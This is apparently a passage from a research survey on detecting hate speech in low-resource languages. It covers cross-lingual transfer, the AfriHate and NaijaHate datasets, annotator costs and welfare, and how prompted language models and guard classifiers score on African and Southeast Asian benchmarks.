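Pooling whole datasets can hurt performance, as the Persian results show. An alternative is to add only the posts likely to help. *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) describes a system that starts with a small set of labelled posts in the target language. For each one, it searches labelled datasets in other languages for the posts with the most similar vectors and adds them to the training data. In tests on eight languages, this raised macro F1 by up to 10% in some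 cases with fewer than 50 target-language posts.

Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of the idea in *A Neighborhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging*. Their system compares each new post with similar labelled posts when classifying it. It can use new examples in the source language without full retraining, which would be useful when slang changes quickly.

Both methods depend on the same vectors as ordinary transfer. If the model places an Italian exclamation close to English misogyny, a search starting from an Italian post with that exclamation will return the wrong English examples. A local label on the post can partly correct the mistake, which is one reason to start with a few local posts instead of none.

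Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained several different models on the source language, used them to label unlabelled posts in the target language, and then trained on those labels. This improved their results and requires no annotators, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share.

### Keyword spotting on the radio

Text classifiers are of little use where people spread hate mainly by voice. Joola, a language of southern Senegal, is common on local radio but rarely written, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*.

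Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023), in *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages*, tested two ways to find keywords in Swahili and Wolof speech. One was to train a speech recogniser and search its transcripts. The other transferred a model trained on other languages and needed no transcripts in the target language. The researchers trained this model on pairs of recordings of the same word in Abkhazian, Basque, Czech, Swedish and Tamil, so that it learned to give both recordings similar vectors. They then averaged the model's vectors for ten spoken examples of each Swahili or Wolof keyword. To find the keyword, the system cut the audio into short overlapping pieces and looked for vectors close to that average.

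The recogniser did better on clean recordings of people reading aloud. It reached an F1 score of 98% in Swahili and 90% in Wolof with 30 hours of training speech, and 59% in Swahili and 60% in Wolof with five minutes. The method based on spoken examples reached 57% in Swahili and 50% in Wolof with about one minute of recordings.

The researchers then searched broadcasts from three Kenyan radio stations for 14 Swahili words that local experts considered inflammatory, including "mende" (cockroaches) and "panga" (machete). A native speaker checked 100 clips from each system.

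| System | Clips that contained a keyword |
|---|---|
| Recogniser, 30 hours of training speech | 52% |
| Recogniser, one hour | 42% |
| Recogniser, five minutes | 36% |
| Spoken examples, about one minute | 45% |

The system that used spoken examples did about as well as the recogniser trained on 30 hours of transcribed speech. The recognisers may have been affected more by the change to noisy audio. Music made up 30% of the clips from the 30-hour recogniser and 2% of those from the spoken-example system. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, because 100 clips per system are too few to rank the four systems reliably. The comparison also favours the spoken-example system, because the native speaker checked its 100 best matches but a random selection of the recognisers' matches. Nobody counted the keywords that the systems missed.

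A keyword match also doesn't establish that a clip contains hate speech. The list includes the Swahili words for "tribe", "states" and "riddle", which broadcasters use every day, and the researchers intended human moderators to judge the clips. In Wolof, they tested only ordinary words in clean read speech. The results show that a team can start searching Swahili radio with very few recordings, but they don't show how much of what it finds would be hate speech.

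## Datasets annotated by native speakers

Even a classifier built by transfer needs posts labelled by native speakers for testing. Several teams have recruited speakers to label posts, mostly for African languages. Labels from local speakers can greatly improve a classifier, although its scores still fall sharply on random samples of posts.

### How the AfriHate team found hateful tweets

*AfriHate* presents a dataset of 90,437 tweets in 15 languages: Algerian Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Moroccan Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yorùbá and Zulu. Of these, Twitter's language filter supported only Amharic and Tigrinya, so the researchers had to search for tweets in the other 13 by keyword, hashtag, account and location.

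Native speakers first listed hateful, abusive and controversial words. The team then asked social media influencers to share an anonymous form with their followers, who added words of their own. It also took terms from two existing word lists, which native speakers checked. The final lists ranged from 36 words for Swahili to 626 for Kinyarwanda.

In a pilot, most of the Hausa tweets found by keyword searches were neither hateful nor abusive. One reason was words such as "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it finds many people talking to or about their friends.

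For eight languages, each annotator first searched a separate pool of tweets for those that seemed hateful or abusive, and several people then labelled the selected tweets. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, some from the profiles of public figures who often posted abuse.

The team also had to build its own language identifier, because existing ones did badly on African tweets, which often mix languages. The team started with AfroXLMR, a multilingual model adapted to African languages, and trained it further on text in 511 languages, then fine-tuned it on social media posts whose language was known. Annotators flagged any remaining tweets in the wrong language, and the team removed them.

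### Recruiting annotators and measuring agreement

Researchers can hire English annotators within hours on crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. AfriHate recruited and trained native speakers because these sites had no annotators for the African languages it covers. It also appointed a native speaker in each language to check the quality of the labels. Amharic had 11 annotators, while seven of the languages had only three each.

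Three or four people labelled most tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority label counted. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. The team used a version of kappa that assumes people guessing at random would choose each of the three labels equally often:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A kappa of 0.46 therefore means that two annotators gave the same label to about 64% of tweets, and 0.81 means about 87%. The 2026 Twitter study used Fleiss' kappa, which is based on a different assumption about chance agreement, so its figures can't be compared with these.

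The screening step probably raised agreement between annotators. Kappa averaged 0.73 in the eight languages with screening and 0.58 in the other seven. Annotators agree more easily on a tweet that a colleague has already picked out as abusive, so a high kappa for Zulu does not mean that hate speech is easier to recognize in Zulu than in Somali.

The share of hateful tweets also varies widely by language. Annotators labelled 58% of the Tigrinya tweets as hateful but only 3% of the Yorùbá ones. Four languages (Swahili, Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic) account for 69% of the 16,666 hateful tweets. These shares reflect how the team collected the tweets and are not estimates of how common hate is in each language.

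### What classifiers learned from AfriHate

The team fine-tuned a newer version of AfroXLMR on all 15 languages together and on each language separately. The classifier trained on all the languages had an average macro F1 of 78.16%, compared with 76.45% for the separate classifiers. In the experiments by Bokaei and colleagues, pooling all the languages had badly hurt performance on Persian and Malay. Pooling may have worked better here because one team had labelled all the tweets with the same three categories.

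Both averages look too high to be macro F1. The paper's scores by class, which come from a single run, imply a macro F1 of 74.3% for the shared classifier and 72.5% for the separate ones. The reported averages fit an average weighted by class size. Such weighting hides failures on hate when hate is the smallest class. For example, the separate Yorùbá classifier scored 72% overall, but its F1 for hate was only 6.9%.

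The table shows F1 for the hateful class in some of the languages.

| | Hateful tweets in the dataset | Separate classifier | Shared classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 52.8% | 49.1% |
| Somali | 388 | 30.8% | 32.9% |
| Hausa | 343 | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Xhosa | 210 | 66.2% | 72.0% |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 6.9% | 11.8% |
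| Zulu | 147 | 68.8% | 79.6% |

The Yorùbá classifiers had at most 50 hateful tweets for training and tuning, because every test set contains at least 100 tweets of each class and only 150 Yorùbá tweets were hateful. The Zulu classifiers had no more hateful tweets than that but found most of the hate. Nearly all the Zulu hate was about ethnicity, while Yorùbá hate had more varied targets, so 50 examples may have covered much more of the Zulu hate. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 labelled examples, reached 53% on Yorùbá hate.

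Unlabelled text can partly make up for missing labels. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) pretrained AfroXLMR further on 3.56 million sentences from Twitter and news sites, then fine-tuned it on AfriHate. Average macro F1 rose from 65.17% to 69.83%. Yorùbá rose from 53.44% to 77.9%, a score too high for a classifier that still missed nearly all the hate. The other languages gained about 3 points on average, though Hausa, Somali and Swahili scored slightly lower than before.

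### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

AfriHate's posts were collected by searching for abuse, so they can't be used to measure how well a classifier would perform on ordinary posts. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) labels 35,976 Nigerian tweets, of which 29,999 form a random sample. Earlier Nigerian hate speech datasets, including the three that Tonneau and colleagues list alongside NaijaHate for HateDay, covered particular targets or events, such as hate against Fulani herders or posts about elections.

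The NaijaHate team collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin. The four annotators were a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman. Three of them labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 90% of the tweets.

The table shows average precision for several classifiers. The held-out tweets are labelled examples that the team kept back from each classifier's own training dataset, so the scores in the held-out column come from different posts for each classifier.

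| Labelled training data | Pretrained model | Held-out tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaHate | BERTweet (English tweets) | 83.6% | 34.0% ± 4.4 |
| NaijaHate | NaijaXLM-T (Nigerian tweets) | 83.4% | 33.7% ± 4.5 |
| NaijaHate | XLM-T (tweets in many languages) | 79.0% | 22.5% ± 3.7 |
| Nigerian, hate against Fulani herders | XLM-T | 62.0% | 3.3% ± 0.6 |
| Nigerian, protests and an election | XLM-T | 70.5% | 1.9% ± 0.5 |
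| US posts | XLM-T | 84.2% | 0.6% ± 0.1 |
| Perspective API | – | – | 4.3% ± 2.6 |

The US-trained classifier scored best on held-out data and worst on random Nigerian tweets. For example, it gave very high hate scores to the Hausa greeting "ya kike" ("how are you") because the second word is spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English.

Nigerian labels alone were not enough to ensure good performance. XLM-T did poorly on the random tweets after training on either of the two older Nigerian datasets, because a classifier trained only on hate against herders will miss most hate against women. The same model reached 22.5% when trained on NaijaHate's labels, which cover more targets.

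Some of NaijaHate's advantage comes from its definition of hate speech, since the same four people labelled the training and test tweets under the same guidelines. The best score for Nigeria fell from 30.9% in HateDay to 5% under Twitter's own policy, so a company with a different policy would probably have to relabel the tweets before the dataset helped it much.

The team also pretrained NaijaXLM-T on all 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, which took about ten days on 16 graphics processors. A second version, pretrained on 198 million of the tweets, did almost as well (33.1%). XLM-T, which was further pretrained on the same number of tweets from around the world, scored 22.5%, so the difference comes from the kind of text, not the amount. BERTweet did as well as the Nigerian models without any special pretraining, probably because most Nigerian tweets are in English, so a team working on Hausa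 or Amharic could not count on the same result.

### Choosing tweets to label

NaijaHate's training data came from two searches. The first combined 89 insulting words with the names of 12 communities, including ethnic groups, religions and women. The team labelled 1,607 of the matching tweets, and about a third were hateful. It also included some tweets that only named a community, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the name as a sign of hate.

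For the second search, the team used active learning, in which a classifier helps to choose the next posts for people to label:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the tweets labelled so far.
2. Run it on 100 million unlabelled tweets and rank them by score.
3. Take 100 tweets from the top 10%, spread from the very highest scores to much lower ones, and have people label them.
4. Add the new labels to the training data and start again.

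After 25 rounds, the team had 2,405 more tweets with a majority label, about a quarter of them hateful. Of these hateful tweets, 72.5% contained none of the keywords from the first search, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets from that search. In the random sample, 93.8% of the hateful tweets, or about 46 of 49, contained none of the keywords. Training data collected only by keyword would have included few such tweets.

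To test whether this variety helped, the team cut both training sets to the same size, with the same share of hate speech. Classifiers trained on the tweets selected through active learning did significantly better on the random sample. The gain was especially large for models that had not been pretrained on African text.

AfriHate describes active learning as a poor fit for under-resourced African languages because the models that choose the tweets tend to be culturally insensitive. It reused some NaijaHate tweets for its Nigerian Pidgin data but relabelled those marked as hateful or offensive. People labelled every tweet in NaijaHate, so a bad model could not add false labels, but it could still keep whole types of hate out of the dataset by giving them low scores. Choosing tweets by keyword can also leave out whole types of hate, and in NaijaHate it produced a narrower set than active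 learning did.

### How many tweets people would have to read

Even the best Nigerian classifiers make too many mistakes to remove tweets automatically. For NaijaXLM-T, no threshold gave more than 50% precision and 50% recall together, and its best F1 was 39.5%. Tonneau and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if moderators read the highest-scoring tweets. The share of all tweets that they would have to read is:

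share = recall × prevalence / precision

In the random sample, 0.16% of tweets were hateful. Nigerian Twitter had about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so at that rate, about 1,470 a day would have been hateful.

| | Tweets read per day | Hateful tweets found | Tweets read for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by score | 9,200 | about 880 (60%) | 10 |
| Top 10% by score | 92,000 | about 1,120 (76%) | 82 |
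| Random 1% | 9,200 | about 15 (1%) | 625 |

At 100 tweets an hour, 12 people could read the top 1% of tweets in an eight-hour day, while reading the top 10% would take 115 people. The additional people would each find far fewer hateful tweets, about one in every 350 they read. A small team with this classifier could find a useful share of the hate on Nigerian Twitter, but finding nearly all of it would require a far larger staff.

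These estimates rest on only 49 hateful tweets. With so few, a measured recall of 60%, or about 29 tweets, means the true recall could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The sample is also consistent with roughly 1,100 to 2,000 hateful tweets per day, and Twitter may have deleted others before the team collected the data.

### Asking speakers for specific kinds of sentences

*A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2024) describes REACT, a dataset in Afrikaans, Korean, Russian and Ukrainian. Instead of starting with a search for posts, the researchers asked native or highly proficient speakers to supply positive, neutral and hateful sentences about a particular group, such as Black people, women or Ukrainian war victims. Some sentences of each kind contained swearing and some did not. A classifier trained on equal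 numbers of each type can't simply treat swear words as a sign of hate, a mistake that caused many of the errors in Nozza's Italian test.

The speakers took most of the roughly 10,000 sentences from social media, forums and news sites and made up others. For most groups, tools such as ChatGPT generated less than 20% of the sentences, which the speakers then corrected. This method needs no access to Twitter's data and can produce examples of rare kinds of hate speech, but the sentences reflect what the speakers thought of and may not match what people usually post.

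Ye and colleagues also tested federated learning, which lets people train a filter without sending their posts to a company. Each phone trains a copy of the classifier on its owner's examples and sends only the changes in the model to a server, which averages the changes from many phones and sends back an improved model. The team simulated this with four users, each with up to 15 labelled sentences about one group.

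With 15 sentences for each group, the larger of the two models scored 0.17 and 0.09 higher than Perspective in macro F1 on the two Afrikaans groups, and 0.08 and 0.11 lower on the two Russian ones. Perspective supports Russian but not Afrikaans, and it often missed Afrikaans slurs for gay men. Sharing changes improved the larger model's results for all four groups but worsened the smaller model's for three, so the paper's claim of consistent gains is too strong. Someone could also work out personal information from the changes a phone sends, so Ye and colleagues recommend further protection.

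### Wolof, Swahili and Tigrinya

The first labelled Wolof-French tweets made it possible to build a classifier for Senegal, but labelling such tweets consistently is hard. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, most Senegalese went to school only in French and few follow the official spelling of their own languages. Urban Wolof has also borrowed heavily from French. The Wolof-French abuse model, AbuseBERTWoFr, was trained on nearly 145,000 tweets. The annotated corpus has only 3,510, so most of the training text was probably unlabelled or labelled in some other way.

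Algedi Intelligence Labs decided not to use that corpus because its labels were inconsistent. It used AfriHate's Swahili tweets instead for *MAKINI-Hate v1*, a 2026 classifier from Nairobi for Swahili and French. The classifier partly fills the gap that HateDay found in Kenya, although the developer did not train it on tweets that mix Swahili and English. The developer also merged AfriHate's hateful and abusive tweets into one class. About two thirds of the Swahili tweets in that class are merely abusive, so the classifier would flag many insults that attack no protected group.

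The classifier's macro F1 is 92% in Swahili and 79% in French. Algedi Intelligence Labs attributes the difference to the French training posts, which came from Europe and contained no African slang. But the French test posts seem to come from the same European collection, so the test can't measure how well the classifier works on posts from Dakar or Kinshasa. As of March 2026, the developer knew of no public dataset of hate speech in African French.

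An earlier version of the classifier had a macro F1 of 88% during training but labelled every test post as normal. The developer found the fault, a software error, by checking the score for each class on the test set.

Tigrinya now has a second large dataset. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents 13,717 YouTube comments that nine native speakers labeled for abuse, sentiment and topic. A small fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 86.67% for abuse detection. AfriHate consists of tweets, so researchers could use these comments to check whether a Tigrinya classifier works beyond Twitter, at least for abuse in general.

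### Bangla classifiers on new posts

Bangla has several datasets with tens of thousands of posts, and classifiers do well on them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) tested whether those classifiers also work on other posts. They trained six models on existing datasets and tested them on about 200 new posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

BanglaBERT, a model pretrained on Bangla text, fell from an F1 of 91.4% on the existing datasets to 75.3% on the new posts. It scored 63.4% on implicit hate, such as sarcasm. An older type of model fell from 78.0% accuracy to 51.2%. A program that flagged every post would have been 65% accurate, because 65% of the new posts were hateful.

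Emojis caused some of the errors. Nearly half of the new posts contained them, and a laughing face can turn a compliment into mockery. Replacing emojis with words that described their meaning raised BanglaBERT's F1 from 0.63 to 0.75. Many teams delete emojis when they clean their data, so this would be an easy improvement.

The test exaggerates how badly the classifiers would do on typical hateful posts, because Tisha and colleagues looked for indirect and emoji-filled ones. About 8% of the posts were synthetic. Only 60 posts contained implicit hate, so the 63.4% figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

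The labels are also a problem. One post that counts as implicit hate reads "You're such a great patriot!" with a laughing emoji, and one of the training datasets labels "All politicians are thieves" as hate speech. Neither attacks anyone for a protected characteristic. A classifier that did not flag the first post would score lower on this test, even though it would be correct under most definitions of hate speech. Tisha and colleagues warn that such tools could suppress political satire.

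### Cost and annotators' wellbeing

NaijaHate paid annotators $12 an hour, which is above Nigeria's minimum wage. If each person labelled 100 tweets an hour, labelling the random sample would have cost about $10,800 in wages, or $220 for each of the 49 hateful tweets. Active learning would have cost about $900 in wages for about 600 hateful tweets, or $1.50 each. Teams rarely label random samples because of this difference in cost.

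A random sample with 500 hateful tweets would have cost about $110,000 at the same rate. Tonneau and colleagues, funded by the World Bank and the British government, say their budget did not allow a larger sample. The AfriHate team had a grant from Lacuna Fund, whose founders include Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation. These sums are modest for a large platform, but a university department in Dakar or Addis Ababa could hardly afford them without a grant.

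The most efficient ways to find hate speech also put the most strain on annotators, who have to read more of it. In NaijaHate's random sample, fewer than 2% of the tweets were hateful or offensive. In AfriHate's Twi data, the figure was 95%, and the same three people labelled all 3,901 tweets. The three Nigerian Pidgin annotators each read 10,599 tweets, about 60% of them hateful or abusive. Annotators who belong to the groups under attack may find this work especially distressing.

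AfriHate's annotators earned more than the minimum wage, could contact the team about any distress and could stop at any time. Tonneau and colleagues told annotators in advance what kind of material they would read. For REACT, Ye and colleagues obtained the speakers' consent and had a second person check only a small random sample of the sentences, so that fewer people would have to read them. Annotators may find it hard to stop when a language has only three of them and the project depends on them all. Larger teams would reduce each person's exposure but cost more to train.

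### Ageing datasets and use by censors

NaijaHate's data, like AfriHate's, ends in 2023, so classifiers trained on either will miss newer insults. Updating a classifier takes far fewer labels than building one, and a team could repeat NaijaHate's labeling rounds of 100 tweets every few months. Labeling one round would cost about $36 at NaijaHate's wage. Getting a large, current collection of tweets to choose from would cost much more.

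A government could use hate speech detection tools to find its critics. The risk is greatest where datasets count attacks on political groups as hate. Politics is the most common target of hate in AfriHate, and about three quarters of the hateful Tigrinya tweets attack people over politics. Some of these tweets were dangerous during the war in Tigray. But a classifier trained on them could also give high scores to angry posts about a ruling party, and an official could use those scores to decide whom to investigate.

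Governments can also censor without these tools. Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, after the company deleted a tweet by the president. Keeping datasets secret would therefore offer limited protection and leave moderators and independent researchers without them. Labeling political hate separately, as AfriHate does, would be a more useful precaution because developers could then leave it out.

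AfriHate and NaijaHate replace usernames with a placeholder, although someone could still search for a tweet's wording. AfriHate asks that nobody use its data to build tools that remove posts automatically. It also asks for native or near-native speakers to review what a classifier flags, and limits the intended users to people who understand the technology's faults, such as moderators and researchers.

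The team cannot practically enforce this because anyone can download the data. MAKINI-Hate was trained partly on AfriHate, and its developer plans to add a recommendation to each result in the next version. The sample output for a hateful post calls automated action "defensible".

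## Prompting general-purpose language models where no classifier exists

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a post is hateful, in almost any language and without labelling any examples. If the answers were reliable, a language would not need its own classifier. Prompted models find hate in some languages where trained classifiers miss nearly all of it. But they have trouble with slang and with posts that condemn hate, and in most languages nobody has tested them on hate speech.

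### How prompting works

A prompt for detecting hate speech usually contains a definition of hate speech, a list of possible labels and the post to be labelled. It may also include a few labelled examples. *AfriHate* uses five such prompts, with definitions from the United Nations and a dictionary. Four of them ask only for a label (hate, abuse or neutral), while the fifth tells the model to explain its reasoning first.

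Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the model unchanged, so the user has to send any examples again with every post. The prompt is also easy to revise. A company whose hate speech policy does not protect political affiliation can say so in one sentence in the prompt instead of relabelling a dataset.

The main disadvantage is that a prompted model normally returns a label instead of a score, so a moderator with time to read 1,000 of 50,000 flagged posts cannot tell which to read first. Users can sometimes use the probability the model gives to each possible answer instead. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" to classify requests to chatbots. The same probabilities could be used to rank posts, but companies that sell access to a model do not always disclose them.

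Prompt wording also affects the results. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), on Urdu, cites a study of eight languages in which different languages benefited from different prompts. It also cites a study of three South Asian languages in which models did better when the researchers translated posts into English first. A team with no labelled posts can't test which prompt works best in its language.

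### GPT-4o on African tweets

*AfriHate* reports baseline results from early 2025 for GPT-4o and nine open models on tweets in 15 languages. Averaged over languages and prompts, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 62.7% with no examples in the prompt and 71.7% with 20. These averages come from the paper's results table and match its per-language scores, but the paper's text gives 61.9% and 70.8%.

The open models did much worse. Without examples, the best large ones scored about 37%, little better than guessing among three labels. Five examples raised Google's Gemma 2 27B to 57%, but 15 more added only a point or two.

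The table compares GPT-4o with the classifier the team fine-tuned on all 15 languages together. The last two columns give F1 for the hateful class alone, with 20 examples in GPT-4o's prompt.

| | GPT-4o, no examples (macro F1) | GPT-4o, 20 examples (macro F1) | GPT-4o, hate only | Fine-tuned classifier, hate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 75.2% | 77.1% | 53.0% | 11.8% |
| Somali | 63.4% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 32.9% |
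| Nigerian Pidgin | 65.9% | 65.4% | 56.7% | 49.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 62.5% | 74.9% | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| Twi | 52.7% | 75.9% | 54.5% | 60.2% |
| Amharic | 61.8% | 68.1% | 67.9% | 78.2% |
| Tigrinya | 45.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% | 85.0% |
| Hausa | 56.9% | 58.3% | 40.8% | 72.8% |
| Xhosa | 58.9% | 66.1% | 38.5% | 72.0% |

GPT-4o performed best relative to the fine-tuned classifiers in Yorùbá, where the classifiers had too few hateful tweets to learn from. But a shortage of examples does not always favour prompting. Xhosa and Zulu also had very few hateful tweets, and the fine-tuned classifier still did better in both.

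GPT-4o's F1 for hate averaged 62% across all 15 languages, compared with 67% for the fine-tuned classifier, though GPT-4o scored higher in five of them. The fine-tuned classifier had the advantage of having learned from thousands of tweets how this team's annotators used the three labels, while GPT-4o had to infer this from the definitions and 20 examples.

Those 20 examples helped a great deal in Twi and Tigrinya but hardly at all in Hausa or Nigerian Pidgin. Someone who knows the language also has to provide them, so the higher average of 71.7% depends on a little local annotation.

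### Prompting and fine-tuning in Urdu

Studies of Urdu conflict on whether prompting can replace fine-tuning. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested six models on Urdu written in Latin letters. All six did better after fine-tuning than when prompted without examples, and the best reached an F1 of 0.94. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used the same kind of text, adding a few examples to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.56 to 0.67. Mistral-7B is a small model, so these results are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

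*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) found that larger models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 2.5 72B, when given a few examples, did better than trained classifiers in English, Spanish and Urdu. One of the errors it lists is "Keep up the good work, losers", which the models labelled as not hateful. The post attacks no protected group, so the dataset's hateful label is wrong under most definitions.

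### Functional tests

Functional tests, such as those in HateCheck, show what kinds of post a model gets wrong, which an average score does not. Each test uses short sentences to check one ability, such as recognising a threat or understanding "not". Many tests come in contrasting pairs. A hateful sentence might say that a group does not belong in the country, and its harmless counterpart might say that nobody should tell the group it does not belong. A model that reacts only to the shared wording will get one of them wrong.

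In 2022, Multilingual HateCheck extended the original English tests to ten other widely used languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan et al., 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts first used each country's laws to decide which groups to include, so the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam cover people living with HIV, and those for Thailand cover vulnerable workers.

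The team started from 655 English templates with a gap for the name of a group. Language models translated most of them, and native speakers corrected the translations. One Indonesian template is a threat to keep attacking a group until it leaves, while one Tagalog template expresses respect for a group. The team filled the gaps with the names of local groups, and three native speakers checked each of the 16,415 sentences. The team kept the 13,579 that sounded natural and that all three labelled as intended.

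The table shows F1 scores for some of the 12 models that Ng and colleagues tested. The last four languages come from an earlier set of tests for Singapore, where Singlish is the local form of English. The first four columns show prompted models, and the last column shows Gemma after fine-tuning on about 4,000 to 5,000 labelled posts for most languages.

| | OpenAI o3 series | Gemini | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemma, fine-tuned |
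|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89.0% | 84.6% | 74.5% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Tagalog | 82.6% | 78.5% | 66.0% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Thai | 80.2% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 76.6% | 82.3% |
| Vietnamese | 87.6% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| Malay | 85.9% | 80.3% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| Mandarin | 83.3% | 74.8% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| Singlish | 83.1% | 79.9% | 77.0% | 74.5% | 86.2% |
| Tamil | 86.0% | 81.1% | 68.0% | 78.4% | 81.3% |

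The prompted OpenAI model beat every fine-tuned model in five of the eight languages, though its lead in Tagalog was only 0.2 points. Prompting worked much better here than it did with GPT-4o on African tweets. The tests favour general-purpose models because the sentences are short and clear, and the labels follow a published definition instead of one team's habits. The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models date from around the start of 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

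Tagalog was the hardest of the four new languages for eight of the 12 models. The four strongest models did worst in Thai. One model, Pangea, had no Tagalog in its multilingual training and scored 54%, which rose to 68% after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning improved all nine open models in Vietnamese but made seven of them worse in Mandarin. The Mandarin training posts came from websites in mainland China, while the tests were for Singapore and included deliberate misspellings. A well-written prompt can therefore work better than fine-tuning on labelled posts from another country.

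### Slang, implicit hate and counter-speech

Prompted models were good at detecting threats, slurs and hateful swearing in nearly every language. Ng and colleagues found four main weaknesses:

- **Counter-speech:** Models often labelled a post as hateful when it quoted or mentioned hate in order to condemn it. Such posts repeat the hateful words, and models seem to react to those words.
- **Negation:** Models had trouble with harmless sentences that deny a hateful statement.
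- **Implicit hate:** They missed insults that contain no slur, especially ones that rely on a local idiom.
- **Slang:** They struggled with informal expressions whose meaning depends on local culture.

According to the paper's abstract, slang is the hardest area, but in the detailed results the models scored lowest on the two counter-speech tests. Fine-tuning raised those scores, but several models still classified fewer than half of the counter-speech sentences correctly. A platform that used such a model to decide which posts to remove would silence many people who defend the targets of hate.

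Models also detected hate speech about religion and ethnicity more reliably than hate speech about disability or HIV. Some legally protected groups could therefore get little benefit from a model with a good average score.

To get closer to everyday language, the team had a regional language model write another 19,802 sentences. The OpenAI model scored 3 to 8 points lower on these in the four new languages. Some of the drop is probably due to faulty tests, since only 72% of a checked sample met the team's standards. Neither set was designed to test posts that mix languages, which are common in the region. Each test in the main set has at most two sentences, so the set also cannot measure how well a model follows a conversation.

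### Multilingual safety classifiers

Guard models are trained to detect harmful text, but they may not be a better choice than general-purpose models, because most are designed for conversations with chatbots and cover many harms besides hate speech. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares its own guard model with 11 other multilingual ones.

Their language coverage often depends on transfer between languages. *CREST* (2025) divides 100 languages into groups and trains a classifier on machine translations into 13 widely used ones, with at least one from each group. The classifier is expected to work in the other 87 too, though the transfer experiments suggest that the results will be uneven.

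The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reached a macro F1 of 86.1% on a test in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Polish. None of the 17 is African. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well guard models perform in African languages.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose ones. Experts in six African countries had written questions to provoke harmful answers, on themes including hate speech. GPT-5 turned each question into a set of rules, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The tested models had to tell the two apart. The table shows F1 scores for six of the 15.

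| | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general) | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guard) | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| PolyGuard (guard) | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard) | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| NeMoGuard (guard) | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

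The three guard models with low scores in the table cannot apply rules supplied by the user, which puts them at a disadvantage even in English. The gpt-oss-safeguard model can, and it did about as well as the general-purpose models. Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules were left in English rather than translated, so someone who prompts a model about Hausa posts will probably get better results by writing the definition in English. Errors in the translated rules may explain part of this difference.

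Azime and colleagues tested more recent models on chatbot requests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu. Half of the requests were harmful, so guessing would score about 50%. Nearly half of the guard models had an average F1 of 53% or less. The commercial general-purpose models mostly did well, as did AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training on African languages, which scored 90.6%.

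Sorting the requests into ten categories, one of which was hate and harassment, was much harder. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged 54%, and no guard model exceeded 33%. This matters for measuring hate speech because a model may correctly label a text as harmful but confuse hate with another kind of harm.

Real posts are probably harder to classify than these requests. Grok 3 wrote the requests in English, and the researchers told it to make the harmful ones extreme. Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on which requests were harmful, whereas they often disagree about tweets.

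Extra training in English alone can make a model worse in other languages. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a model on English examples of harmful content and tested it on HateCheck in other languages. The model generally did worse than before the training and was especially poor at recognising slurs.

### Refusals

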